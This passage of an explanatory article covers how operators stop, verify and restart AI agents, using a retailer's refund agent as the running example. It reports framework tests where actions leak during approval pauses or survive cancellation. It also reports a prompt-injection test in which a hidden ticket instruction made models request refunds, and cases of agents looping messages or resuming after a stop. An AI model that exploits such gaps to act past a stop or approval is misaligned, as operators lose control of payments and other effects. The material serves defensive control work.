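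Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see when this happens. LangGraph divides a workflow into steps and runs the branches of each step together. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A developer using LangGraph could therefore prevent effects during the pause by never placing one in the same step as an approval request.

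A faster employee wouldn't help. In one demonstration, the tool sent a real web request that arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action took effect every time.

The second column covers the double refund described earlier, which happens when a framework reruns an interrupted step. Both versions of LangGraph do this, as its documentation describes. Three other frameworks record finished work and don't repeat it.

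The frameworks differ most on timeouts. OpenAI's framework won't let a developer attach its built-in timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids implying that the timeout would stop the tool. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline, lets the effect happen, and then reports a timeout. At least one framework passed each test except those for the approval pause and cancellation on a thread, so many of these failures are avoidable.

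Khan tested the versions available in mid-2026, and later releases may behave differently. Public bug reports suggest that users also encounter some of the failures. Khan found 13 relevant incidents, of which 5 involved parallel approvals, 6 involved repeated work and 2 involved cancellation. In one of the cancellation incidents, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user cancelled it. No report described a second action being carried out while a person was deciding, although an operator might easily miss this.

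### How often models trigger the leak

The approval leak can occur only when a model requests several actions in one reply. Khan gave five models ten tasks, each with one action that would need approval and two harmless lookups. Across 100 runs of each task, GPT-4o combined the sensitive action with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it requested that action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rate varied widely by task. GPT-4o combined them in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but in no runs of a transfer task, while Claude combined them in 34 runs of the transfer task.

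Khan next connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks that had produced the pattern. An effect occurred during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. The fourth model, from DeepSeek, caused none because it never combined the actions.

These 215 leaks occurred during approval pauses, so they don't measure failed cancellations. Khan also placed the sensitive action in a branch beside the pause, so every reply with the pattern was almost certain to cause a leak. The figure mainly shows how often these models produce the pattern on tasks that encourage it.

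Khan recorded 431 replies in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with a shop and an airline. In 71 of them, the model requested at least one action that would need approval, and none of those 71 also included a lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o requested two or more actions that would need approval in 9 of the 52 replies where it requested any, while Claude never requested more than one at once.

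Some jobs are more likely to produce this pattern. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because they were likely to produce the pattern, but such tasks are not unusual. In τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of the 115 shop tasks need at least two sensitive actions. A refund agent that pays a customer and emails them also does this kind of job.

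An attacker can also cause an action to run during an approval pause. In Khan's test, a customer-support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund and the lookups together in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. LangGraph issued the refund during the approval pause in all 121 of these cases.

The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on a model acting one step at a time. The next model it installs may take several steps at once, and the framework wouldn't prevent that.

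### What Temporal fixes

A developer might respond by moving the agent to Temporal, whose scheduler came up earlier. Temporal is designed to let long programs survive crashes, and it records the result of each completed action. Khan ran the same kinds of test on it:

| Test | Result in Temporal |
|---|---|
| Resume after a pause | The finished action did not happen again |
| Parallel action during an approval wait | The action went ahead |
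| Cancellation | The action finished, unless it sent regular progress signals |
| Timeout | The action finished after the caller saw the timeout |

Temporal would therefore prevent the double refund. It doesn't guarantee that waiting for approval in one branch will pause the others, so Khan doesn't count the second result as a broken guarantee. A running action can detect that somebody has cancelled it only through progress signals, which Temporal calls heartbeats. The retailer would have to add heartbeats to every tool that might need to stop, and would still need another way to hold refunds during an approval.

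### Cancelling, blocking or rolling back

Khan tested stopping one action at a time. Zhan and colleagues compared the stop controls in A2A and LangGraph on whole workflows, after one agent had spread bad data to others. In some runs, agents that had read the bad data took extra actions and started new tasks.

| Control | No wrong effect after the alert, bad data only | No wrong effect after the alert, with extra actions | Healthy work kept without redoing it |
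|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| A2A: block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | No median given |
| LangGraph: roll back and rerun | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
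| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

A2A can act on separate agents, so its narrow controls preserve work unaffected by the bad data but don't stop agents that have already read it. LangGraph treats the workflow as one unit, and cancelling the workflow prevented every wrong effect but discarded all the work at risk. Khan had tested cancelling LangGraph at the worst moment, when a tool was already running on a thread, and these runs may not have included that case.

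LangGraph can roll back to a saved state from before the fault and run the rest again. This finished most of the healthy work, but it also repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions in the outside world. While switching a lamp on twice does no harm, repeating a refund would pay the customer twice, and rolling back the software does not reverse the payment.

### A fence before the commit point

All these failures have the same final step, in which code that should have stopped sends its request anyway. A fence is a check just before the commit point that refuses effects from stopped work. Khan built one called SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the agent framework. Before a tool causes an effect, it must ask SoundGate, which goes through these checks in order:

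1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

In the earlier example, the background thread would request permission at 01:50:02. SoundGate would deny the request because the administrator had cancelled the run two seconds earlier. The thread could keep running, but no money would move. A hold also applies to one effect at a time, so the worker could keep looking up orders while a refund waits for approval.

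SoundGate identifies an effect by its run and a label, such as "refund" followed by an order number. If the retailer's code created a new label for every attempt, SoundGate wouldn't recognise a repeated refund. If a customer returned two items from one order and both refunds had the same label, SoundGate would block the second refund. The wrongly blocked refund is easier to notice, because the customer will complain.

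When Khan routed the tools through SoundGate, it blocked every failure found in the six frameworks and reduced the 215 leaks in the live runs to none in 1,200. To check that it didn't block legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with immediate approval, and all 20 changes to shop records went through. The checks took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Twenty conversations are too few to measure a small effect on task success, but the delay is negligible for a refund.

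SoundGate can also save its decisions to disk before answering, which raises the typical delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds under load. When Khan killed the program in this mode and restarted it, it still refused the duplicates and the cancelled work. While SoundGate is unavailable, tools must treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

The arrangement works only if every effect passes through the gate. Khan's connecting code was only 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, but a developer also has to find every tool that needs it. The refund agent's cron script contacts the payment service directly, so its 5 retries would bypass SoundGate.

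An operator can use the operating system to enforce the condition. Khan ran five of the frameworks on a restricted network where tools could reach only SoundGate. When a tool skipped the check and tried to connect elsewhere, the operating system blocked the connection. A tool that someone forgot to route through the check therefore causes a visible error instead of an unapproved payment. Network restrictions don't prevent other effects, such as changes to a shared file, which need separate restrictions.

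The fence also leaves a short gap between the release and the effect. A worker could receive a release at 01:49:59 and not send the refund until 01:50:01, after the cancellation. Khan acknowledges that SoundGate can't recall an effect it has released. The retailer should therefore confirm the stop only once it knows the outcome of every released refund.

### Which claims Khan proved and which Khan tested

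Khan proved some claims about SoundGate mathematically and checked others by ordinary testing. The proofs apply to a simplified formal description of the program's decision rules.

| Claim | Evidence | What Khan checked |
|---|---|---|
| The rules never release a rejected effect, a duplicate or an effect from a cancelled run | Proofs for any number of runs, and a search of up to 75 million states | The model |
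| The program makes the same decisions as the model | 12 million random operations with no difference, plus every operation in a small case | The code |
| Requests that arrive together don't break the rules | A search of the possible timings in three small scenarios | The code |
| SoundGate blocks the failures in the six frameworks | Repeated test runs | The code, with each tested tool connected |
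| Every effect passes through SoundGate | No proof, because this is a condition the operator must meet | Each operator's own set-up |

The proofs are strong evidence that the rules are sound, but the program could still differ from the model in a way that 12 million operations did not reveal. The checking exposed two faults, both of which Khan fixed. One could have released the same effect twice if a tool resubmitted a held request without the approval requirement.

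An operator who runs SoundGate on several machines for reliability needs additional software to keep them in agreement. Khan tested that software by running three copies on one computer and killing the lead copy once. Another copy took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused a duplicate, but no proof covers this part of the system.

### Repairing what has already happened

Once an effect has passed its commit point, neither a fence nor a kill can prevent it. The operator can then try to reverse the effect, which removes it, or compensate for it with a new action that offsets the harm.

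| Completed effect | Possible reversal | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund that was too large | Cancel it, in the few cases the payment service allows | Ask the customer to return the difference |
| Coat shipped by mistake | Ask the courier to turn the parcel round | Send a prepaid return label |
| Email with a wrong promise | None once it has arrived | Send a correction, or honour the promise |
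| Wrong price in the shop's records | Restore the old price | Contact customers who bought at the wrong one |

Since 1987, database researchers have had a method called a saga for handling jobs that stop partway. A developer divides a long job into steps and writes a compensating action for each one. If the job fails, the system runs those actions for the steps that have finished. Khan describes a newer system, Atomix, that applies similar ideas to AI agents. It delays the effects it can and compensates for the others if the work fails. Khan objects that some effects, such as a sent email, have no real compensation, so preventing them matters more.

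A compensating action is itself an effect and can also go wrong. If the worker that misread the price list calculates how much each customer owes, it may ask for the wrong amount, so a person should approve the amounts first. SoundGate would refuse any correction sent as part of the cancelled run, so the retailer would need to start a new run for the repairs.

Some actions pass more than one commit point. For example, a hotel may place a hold on a guest's card and charge it later. If an administrator blocks only the charge, the hold stays on the card until it expires or somebody releases it. SoundGate can check each stage separately, but it doesn't undo the first when a person rejects the second.

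### When to let an operation finish

Killing an operation halfway can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose a worker handling a coat exchange charges the customer's card £80 for the new coat, then refunds £80 for the old one. If the administrator kills the worker after the charge but before the refund, the customer has paid £160 for one coat. Letting the exchange finish would take a few more seconds, and even if the refund were £5 too high, that would be easier to correct than a missing refund.

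Killing a process at the wrong moment can also make it repeat work. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph that appears when a program crashes while saving its progress. After the same crash, one machine reran the finished step, duplicating its effects, while another resumed correctly. Several other developers reproduced the duplicates. An administrator who kills a process that issues refunds while it is saving its progress could cause a second payment when it restarts.

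Good records reduce this risk. Joshi's harness logs each action with side effects before starting it. After a kill, an administrator who finds an entry with no result knows that the action may have happened. A cautious harness marks the action's outcome as unknown and checks whether it happened before trying again.

Killing a running action immediately makes sense when every further step does new harm and each step is complete in itself. The email script in the retailer's inventory, for example, has 40 messages left to send. Ending it between two messages stops the rest from going out and leaves nothing half-done.

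The three refunds in progress at 01:50 need more care. The administrator should first block new refunds at the fence, then give the workers ten seconds to record the results of any already released. The administrator can then kill each worker's process group and look up the unresolved refunds in the payment service's list. No worker should retry a refund until someone has checked whether the first attempt paid the customer.

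## Checking the stop, rehearsing it and restarting

Suppose it is now 01:55. The administrator has blocked new refunds, paused the nightly job and ended the workers' processes, and the finance department asks whether the refunds have stopped. The control screens show only which settings the administrator changed. The payment service moves the money, so the administrator has to check there.

### What a status page, a dead process and a quiet log can miss

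A status page can show a task as finished when it has failed, or as still running when it has stopped. Joshi lists a failure in which a chat shows "Done" although the program behind it has crashed three times in a row. In three test runs, Joshi's harness displayed a time at which it would stop retrying a busy model, but gave up about five minutes before that time.

Health checks have a similar weakness, because they usually test whether a program responds, not whether anybody wants what it is doing. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells a story from another blog about four research agents that ran for eleven days and passed every health check. Two of the agents were sending each other messages in a loop, thousands of times a day, and somebody discovered this on opening a bill for $47,000. That is a plausible way to find such a loop, but the story is second-hand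 and its details may be wrong.

An administrator who confirms that a process is dead has checked only that one program. In 15 of 88 runs, Joshi found that programs started by the agent's tools were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

Ending a process can also start new work. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent, and advises disabling that task before stopping the agent. Lu was writing about systems for testing AI models, but many companies run a similar program to relaunch crashed workers. If the retailer's administrator kills a worker before disabling this program, a replacement could be issuing refunds a few seconds later.

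A log may be quiet only because no refund was due. If the cloud worker's refunds came at random times, averaging 2 a minute, it would go 30 seconds without one about 37% of the time. It would go two minutes without one only about 2% of the time, so a two-minute gap is better evidence that the worker has stopped, provided that complaints were waiting. The cron script doesn't write to the worker's log, so it could still be running however long that log stays quiet.

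### Checking where the effects happen

The administrator should therefore check the records of every service where the agent can cause an effect. At 01:55, those records might look like this:

| Service | What to look up | What the administrator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Refunds accepted and refused since 01:49 | The last accepted refund was at 01:50:02, and the service has refused 3 since |
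| Warehouse | Parcels shipped, and messages waiting | No coats have shipped, but 3 messages are waiting |
| Email provider | Messages accepted for delivery | The leftover script has sent 12 of its 40 emails, the last at 01:53 |

The 3 refused refunds show that the block works and that something is still trying to issue refunds. If the workers' logs contain no matching requests, the administrator should look for another sender, such as the helper agent.

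An empty list is weaker evidence, because it may be out of date. If the payment service's list runs five minutes behind, the list at 01:55 includes only records up to 01:50. The administrator should find out how long each service takes to show a new record, then check again after that time.

The administrator can also test the block directly. Lu recommends an independent verifier, which separately checks whether a control worked. In Lu's example, the verifier examines a record of network traffic to see whether a test connection to the internet failed. The retailer could test its block by trying to refund one penny on an order it had placed itself. The test has to use the agent's token and route, because the system could refuse the administrator's account and still accept the worker's. Lu would repeat the check whenever a system change might affect the control.

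Neither the agent nor the control under test should be able to alter the evidence. If a worker's token lets it delete entries from the payment service's list, a clean list proves little. The retailer should also copy the records before anyone cleans up, because cleanup can destroy them, as happened in July when OpenAI replaced its shared repository and erased the messages its agents had exchanged. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, puts collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity in the same stage of the response.

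### Certifying a stop across several services

Checking each service separately can still miss work passing between them, such as the queued message that caused a reserved coat to ship. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that combines the evidence from every service into one verdict. It gives each grant of permission a version number, so that services can distinguish the agent's old permissions from any granted later.

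Suppose the refund agent has been working under version 7. The protocol would stop it in four steps:

1. Retire the old authority. At 01:50:00, a central record marks version 7 as retired, so nobody can use it to issue another token or give a helper permission. The same step fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit.
2. Install a fence at each provider. The payment service starts refusing version 7 at 01:50:02, and the warehouse does so at 01:50:04.
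3. Account for every carrier and message. Each carrier must be closed, have a receipt for an effect that the provider accepted before its fence, or move to another permission that is valid by itself. Each message must have been accepted by a listed service, refused by a fence, or have passed an expiry time that a service enforces.
4. Combine the receipts. Every service signs a report on its own part. A separate program checks that the reports cover the whole list, refer to the same stop and agree about every message.

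The services can't all install their fences at the same instant, so the protocol has to handle refunds that arrive in between. If the payment service accepts a refund at 01:50:01, that refund stands, even though version 7 was already marked as retired in the central record. After installing its fence, the service must issue a receipt showing that it accepted the refund before the fence was in place. It refuses a refund that arrives at 01:50:03.

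Each service uses its own numbered records to determine which event came first. The protocol never compares the payment service's record numbers with those of the central record, because the two systems number their records separately.

### Stopped, not stopped and cannot tell

The checking program can return three verdicts, which Zhu and Wang call "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate".

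| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed service has a fence, and the reports account for everything | Every refund after 01:50:00 has a receipt showing that the payment service accepted it before installing its fence |
| Not stopped | The evidence shows something that can still act | The warehouse reports 3 shipping messages that nobody has dealt with |
| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody has found anything still active | The warehouse has not answered |

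A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the warehouse reports the 3 messages and the hosting firm reports nothing, the verdict is "not stopped", because one active item is enough for that verdict. If reports from the same service contradict each other, the verdict is "cannot tell" unless other evidence shows something still active.

A check that times out must be recorded as "cannot tell", never as "stopped". If the warehouse hasn't answered after ten minutes, its queue might be empty or might hold 3 coats, and there would be no answer in either case. Zhu and Wang point out that an observer who sees the same evidence in both cases can't reliably tell them apart. They also don't accept repeated failed attempts, a majority vote or the agent's own statement as proof of a stop.

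Waiting provides evidence when a service enforces the deadline. If the payment service rejects every token older than 60 minutes, the cloud worker's token is useless after that, whether or not the hosting firm replies. The administrator also has to know that the service's clock is reliable and that the worker can't renew the token or use it to create something longer-lasting. A ten-minute limit on waiting for the warehouse provides no such evidence, because reaching it changes nothing at the warehouse.

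Under the strict rule, a provider that never answers can prevent the retailer from ever certifying its stop. The administrator can still act on the verdict, for instance by asking the warehouse to hold every parcel. The finance department can also get a more exact answer than "stopped": the payment service is refusing the agent's refunds, but up to 3 coats may still ship.

### What Zhu and Wang tested

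Zhu and Wang ran 17 scenarios, and all 17 ended as they had expected. This doesn't mean that 17 stops succeeded, because some scenarios deliberately left out part of the protocol. Seven of them tested what happened to an effect that a worker had scheduled under the old authority:

| Controls in the scenario | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | It went through both times |
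| Old authority retired, no fence | 1 | It went through |
| Old authority retired, with a fence | 2 | The fence refused it both times |
| The same, after restarting the system that keeps the records | 1 | The fence refused it |
| The same, with a program that had opened the records before the stop | 1 | The fence refused it |

In the first five runs, the worker had already scheduled the effect when the controls began to differ, so the fence explains the different results. Retiring the authority alone didn't stop work that was already scheduled. The last two runs checked that the fence would survive a restart and that a program with an outdated copy of the records couldn't get past it.

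Of the 17 scenarios, 6 ended in the verdict "stopped", 3 in "not stopped" and 2 in "cannot tell". In the 2 "cannot tell" scenarios, a service supplied no evidence or had no fence, and the program correctly withheld a certificate. Apart from the cancellation runs, the other scenarios tested narrower rules, such as whether somebody could reopen a message after the records had closed it.

A second program, written separately, reached the same 17 results from the records. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways and recalculated their checksums, the codes that normally reveal tampering. The second program rejected all 44, which shows that it was checking the events and not just the codes.

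No outside service took part in these tests, so they show only that the software followed its rules in the chosen scenarios. The broader claim that the protocol never certifies a false stop rests on a mathematical proof, which applies only if the retailer meets the proof's conditions.

One condition is a complete list of the places where the agent can cause effects. Missing a destination is more dangerous than missing a sender. If nobody listed the third machine's cron entry, the payment service's fence could still block its 5 retries, because they use the old authority. But if the agent could also issue gift cards through a company that nobody had listed, it might keep issuing them under a valid certificate.

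Each provider must also be able to supply the evidence, which means refusing the old version, listing what it accepted before the fence and signing a report. The retailer's payment provider may offer none of this, and the verdict would then stay at "cannot tell". The retailer could put its own gate in front of the payment service, as long as no refund could bypass it. A signature proves only who wrote the report, so the retailer still has to trust that the provider's records are accurate.

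A valid "stopped" verdict means that the old authority can't cause anything new at the listed services. The earlier refunds remain in customers' accounts, and other agents may still be working normally under their own permissions.

### Rehearsing the stop

A drill can reveal missing fences and records before an incident does. The retailer needs a copy of its agent and a stand-in payment service that records refunds without paying anybody. Joshi also replaces the model with a program that sends prepared replies and can hold a reply open for as long as needed, so the tester can choose when the stop arrives.

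Each moment can expose a different fault:

| When to stop the agent | Correct result | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request to the model | The harness doesn't send the request | It calls the model anyway |
| Mid-reply, with half a refund request received | The harness runs no part of it | It issues a refund from the incomplete request |
| While an employee is deciding on a refund | The approval question disappears | The employee clicks "Allow" afterwards, and the refund goes out |
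| Mid-tool, after the refund call has started | The harness reports what really happened to the refund | It reports "aborted" while the refund goes through |
| While waiting to retry a failed call | The retry never happens | The harness treats the stop as another failure and tries again |

Joshi adds a stop during a slow hook and repeats the hook and approval tests 30 times each, because timing faults may appear only occasionally. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

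After every trial, the tester should also look for leftover processes and read the messages the harness sent to the model. Joshi describes a stop that closed an approval question, after which the model received the message "denied, do not retry". At the retailer, a customer could then never receive a correct refund, because the model would wrongly treat it as rejected by an employee.

### Counting late effects

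Timestamps are a poor way to decide whether a refund came after the stop, because clocks on two machines may disagree and two events can share the same millisecond. Joshi found that a test that counted same-millisecond arrivals as "after" the stop gave unreliable results, and recommends sequence numbers instead.

The stand-in payment service can number everything it receives. Just before the harness confirms to the administrator that the agent has stopped, it sends the stand-in a marker. If the marker is number 42, refund 41 was in time and refund 43 was late. This method may count a refund as late if it arrived just before the confirmation appeared on screen, but it won't miss one that arrived afterwards.

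The drill also has to fail when the stop doesn't work. Joshi plants small mistakes in a copy of the harness to check that the tests detect them. The retailer could similarly remove the fence for one trial and deliberately let a refund through. If the drill still shows no late effects, its clean results can't be trusted.

The copy should run the way the real agent does. Joshi's harness could run in two ways, but the default tests covered only one. In the other, 32 recorded comparisons and six test files had been failing unnoticed. A retailer that rehearsed only on its local workers could likewise miss failures on the cloud worker. Automatic retries should also stay on. Khan turned them off when testing Temporal to isolate each control's behaviour, but an operator needs to know what the whole system does.

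Some drills should break the stop control. In the first example in Hemingway's experiments, the agent sensibly checks a stop flag that it can't change, but the code lets the agent keep running if the flag is missing. A misspelled agent name could therefore lead the administrator to set a flag that no worker reads. Deleting the flag during a drill would expose this flaw.

A copy can't show whether the hosting firm answers its phone at 02:00 or whether the administrator's login still works. The retailer should occasionally stop the real agent as well, at a quiet time and with the staff who would be on duty in an incident.

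### How much a clean drill proves

If the retailer runs 20 independent trials and sees no late refunds, the true rate at which stops cause late refunds could still be about 14%, or one in seven. At that rate, the chance of 20 clean trials in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%, which is not low enough to rule out the 14% rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

In general, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the trials have not ruled out:

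p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. If the retailer stops its agent once a month, a 14% failure rate would mean a failed stop about every seven months, and a 1% rate would mean one about every eight years.

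Khan and Munirathinam used two-sided intervals, which give slightly higher limits because they also allow for error in the other direction. Khan's limit was 1.3% for 300 clean runs, and Munirathinam's was 17% for 20 trials. The difference is too small to affect how many trials the retailer should run.

The calculation assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. Repeating the same timing 300 times may amount to one test, because software often does the same thing every time. In Khan's random workflows, for example, whether a parallel effect leaked depended entirely on which step it was in. The retailer should vary exactly when the stop happens within each phase and which worker is handling which complaint.

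Combining trials from different moments can hide a moment when the stop is less reliable. If the retailer runs 60 trials at each of five moments, only 60 of the 300 trials test a stop during an approval. Those 60 can't rule out a failure rate of almost 5% at that moment. To rule out failure rates above about 1% at every moment, the retailer would need 300 trials at each, or 1,500 in total. At one minute each, these would take 25 hours, so a program should run them.

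A one-minute trial also can't detect a refund that goes out after an hour, so a few trials should outlast the 60-minute token and continue past the next scheduled run.

If a late refund occurs, the retailer should find the cause, fix it and start counting again from zero. Discarding the failure as a fluke, or running more trials until a series has no failures, would make the calculation meaningless.

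### Restarting the agent

Restarting can undo a successful stop, as OpenAI found in July when its agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though they say it may also apply to companies that use them. More general official advice is still in preparation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes updating the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

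The retailer could restart its refund agent in this order:

1. Fix the cause. Correct the price list, then recalculate some of the wrong refunds to confirm that the amounts are now right.
2. Replace the credentials. Issue new tokens to the workers that will restart, and keep refusing the old ones.
3. Review the queues. Decide which waiting messages, retries and missed nightly runs should go ahead, and delete the rest.
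4. Settle every action whose outcome is unknown. Look it up at the service that would have carried it out before anybody repeats it.
5. Turn the agent back on in stages, with a named person approving each one.
6. Watch for stopped work that starts again by itself.

Correcting the price list may not remove every copy of the old prices. A worker might have written them into a notes file that all four workers read. Lu warns that saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can affect other agents after the original run ends. The administrator should search for these copies and start each worker with a new conversation.

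Restarting the agent with new credentials is safer if the old fence stays in place. Zhu and Wang's protocol never reactivates a retired version. The retailer would grant the restarted agent version 8, while every service continued to refuse version 7. If a forgotten retry arrived a week later with version 7, the payment service would refuse it. An administrator who lifted the block on all refunds would let that retry through.

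The list of unknown outcomes may include actions that never started, because Joshi's harness marks those as unknown too after a crash. This error is safe, since at worst an employee looks up an action unnecessarily. Some other harnesses block a conversation from continuing until a person has acknowledged the interrupted work.

The command used to resume can also repeat completed actions. According to Zhan and colleagues, replaying a task in CrewAI also reruns every later task. If the administrator replayed a price calculation to check the correction, the refund that followed could be issued again. Khan found public reports of similar problems in other systems, including a developer tool that restarted a workflow from the beginning after a person responded and a system that repeated an approved action when it resumed.

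Turning on one part at a time limits the damage if the repair was incomplete:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What to check before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One local worker can look up orders but not issue refunds | It uses the corrected prices, and a test stop still works |
| 2 | The same worker can issue refunds that an employee approves | The first 20 amounts are right |
| 3 | The same worker can issue refunds without approval for ten minutes | The payment service's list matches the worker's log |
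| 4 | All four workers can issue refunds | Every refund in the next hour has a matching request |
| 5 | The nightly job can run, at first during working hours | No customer receives a second refund |

Twenty correct refunds, like 20 clean stops, are too few to reveal a rare fault. For stage 2, the employee should therefore choose complaints about products whose prices were wrong, because any remaining mistake is most likely to show there.

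Crash recovery could restart the stopped work at any of these stages. Many harnesses leave a marker while a run is active so they can continue the run after a crash. Joshi warns that the marker may survive a deliberate stop, and a restart would then continue work that a person had ended. Joshi hasn't confirmed this with a test, but the retailer has good reason to check for it because it killed its workers' processes to stop them, which can look exactly like a crash.

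To prevent this, the administrator should mark each run as deliberately stopped, in a place the recovery program reads, before killing the process. The retailer can rehearse this with the stand-in payment service by starting a refund job, stopping it, killing the worker and starting the worker again. The job should stay stopped, and the stand-in should receive no more refund requests from it.
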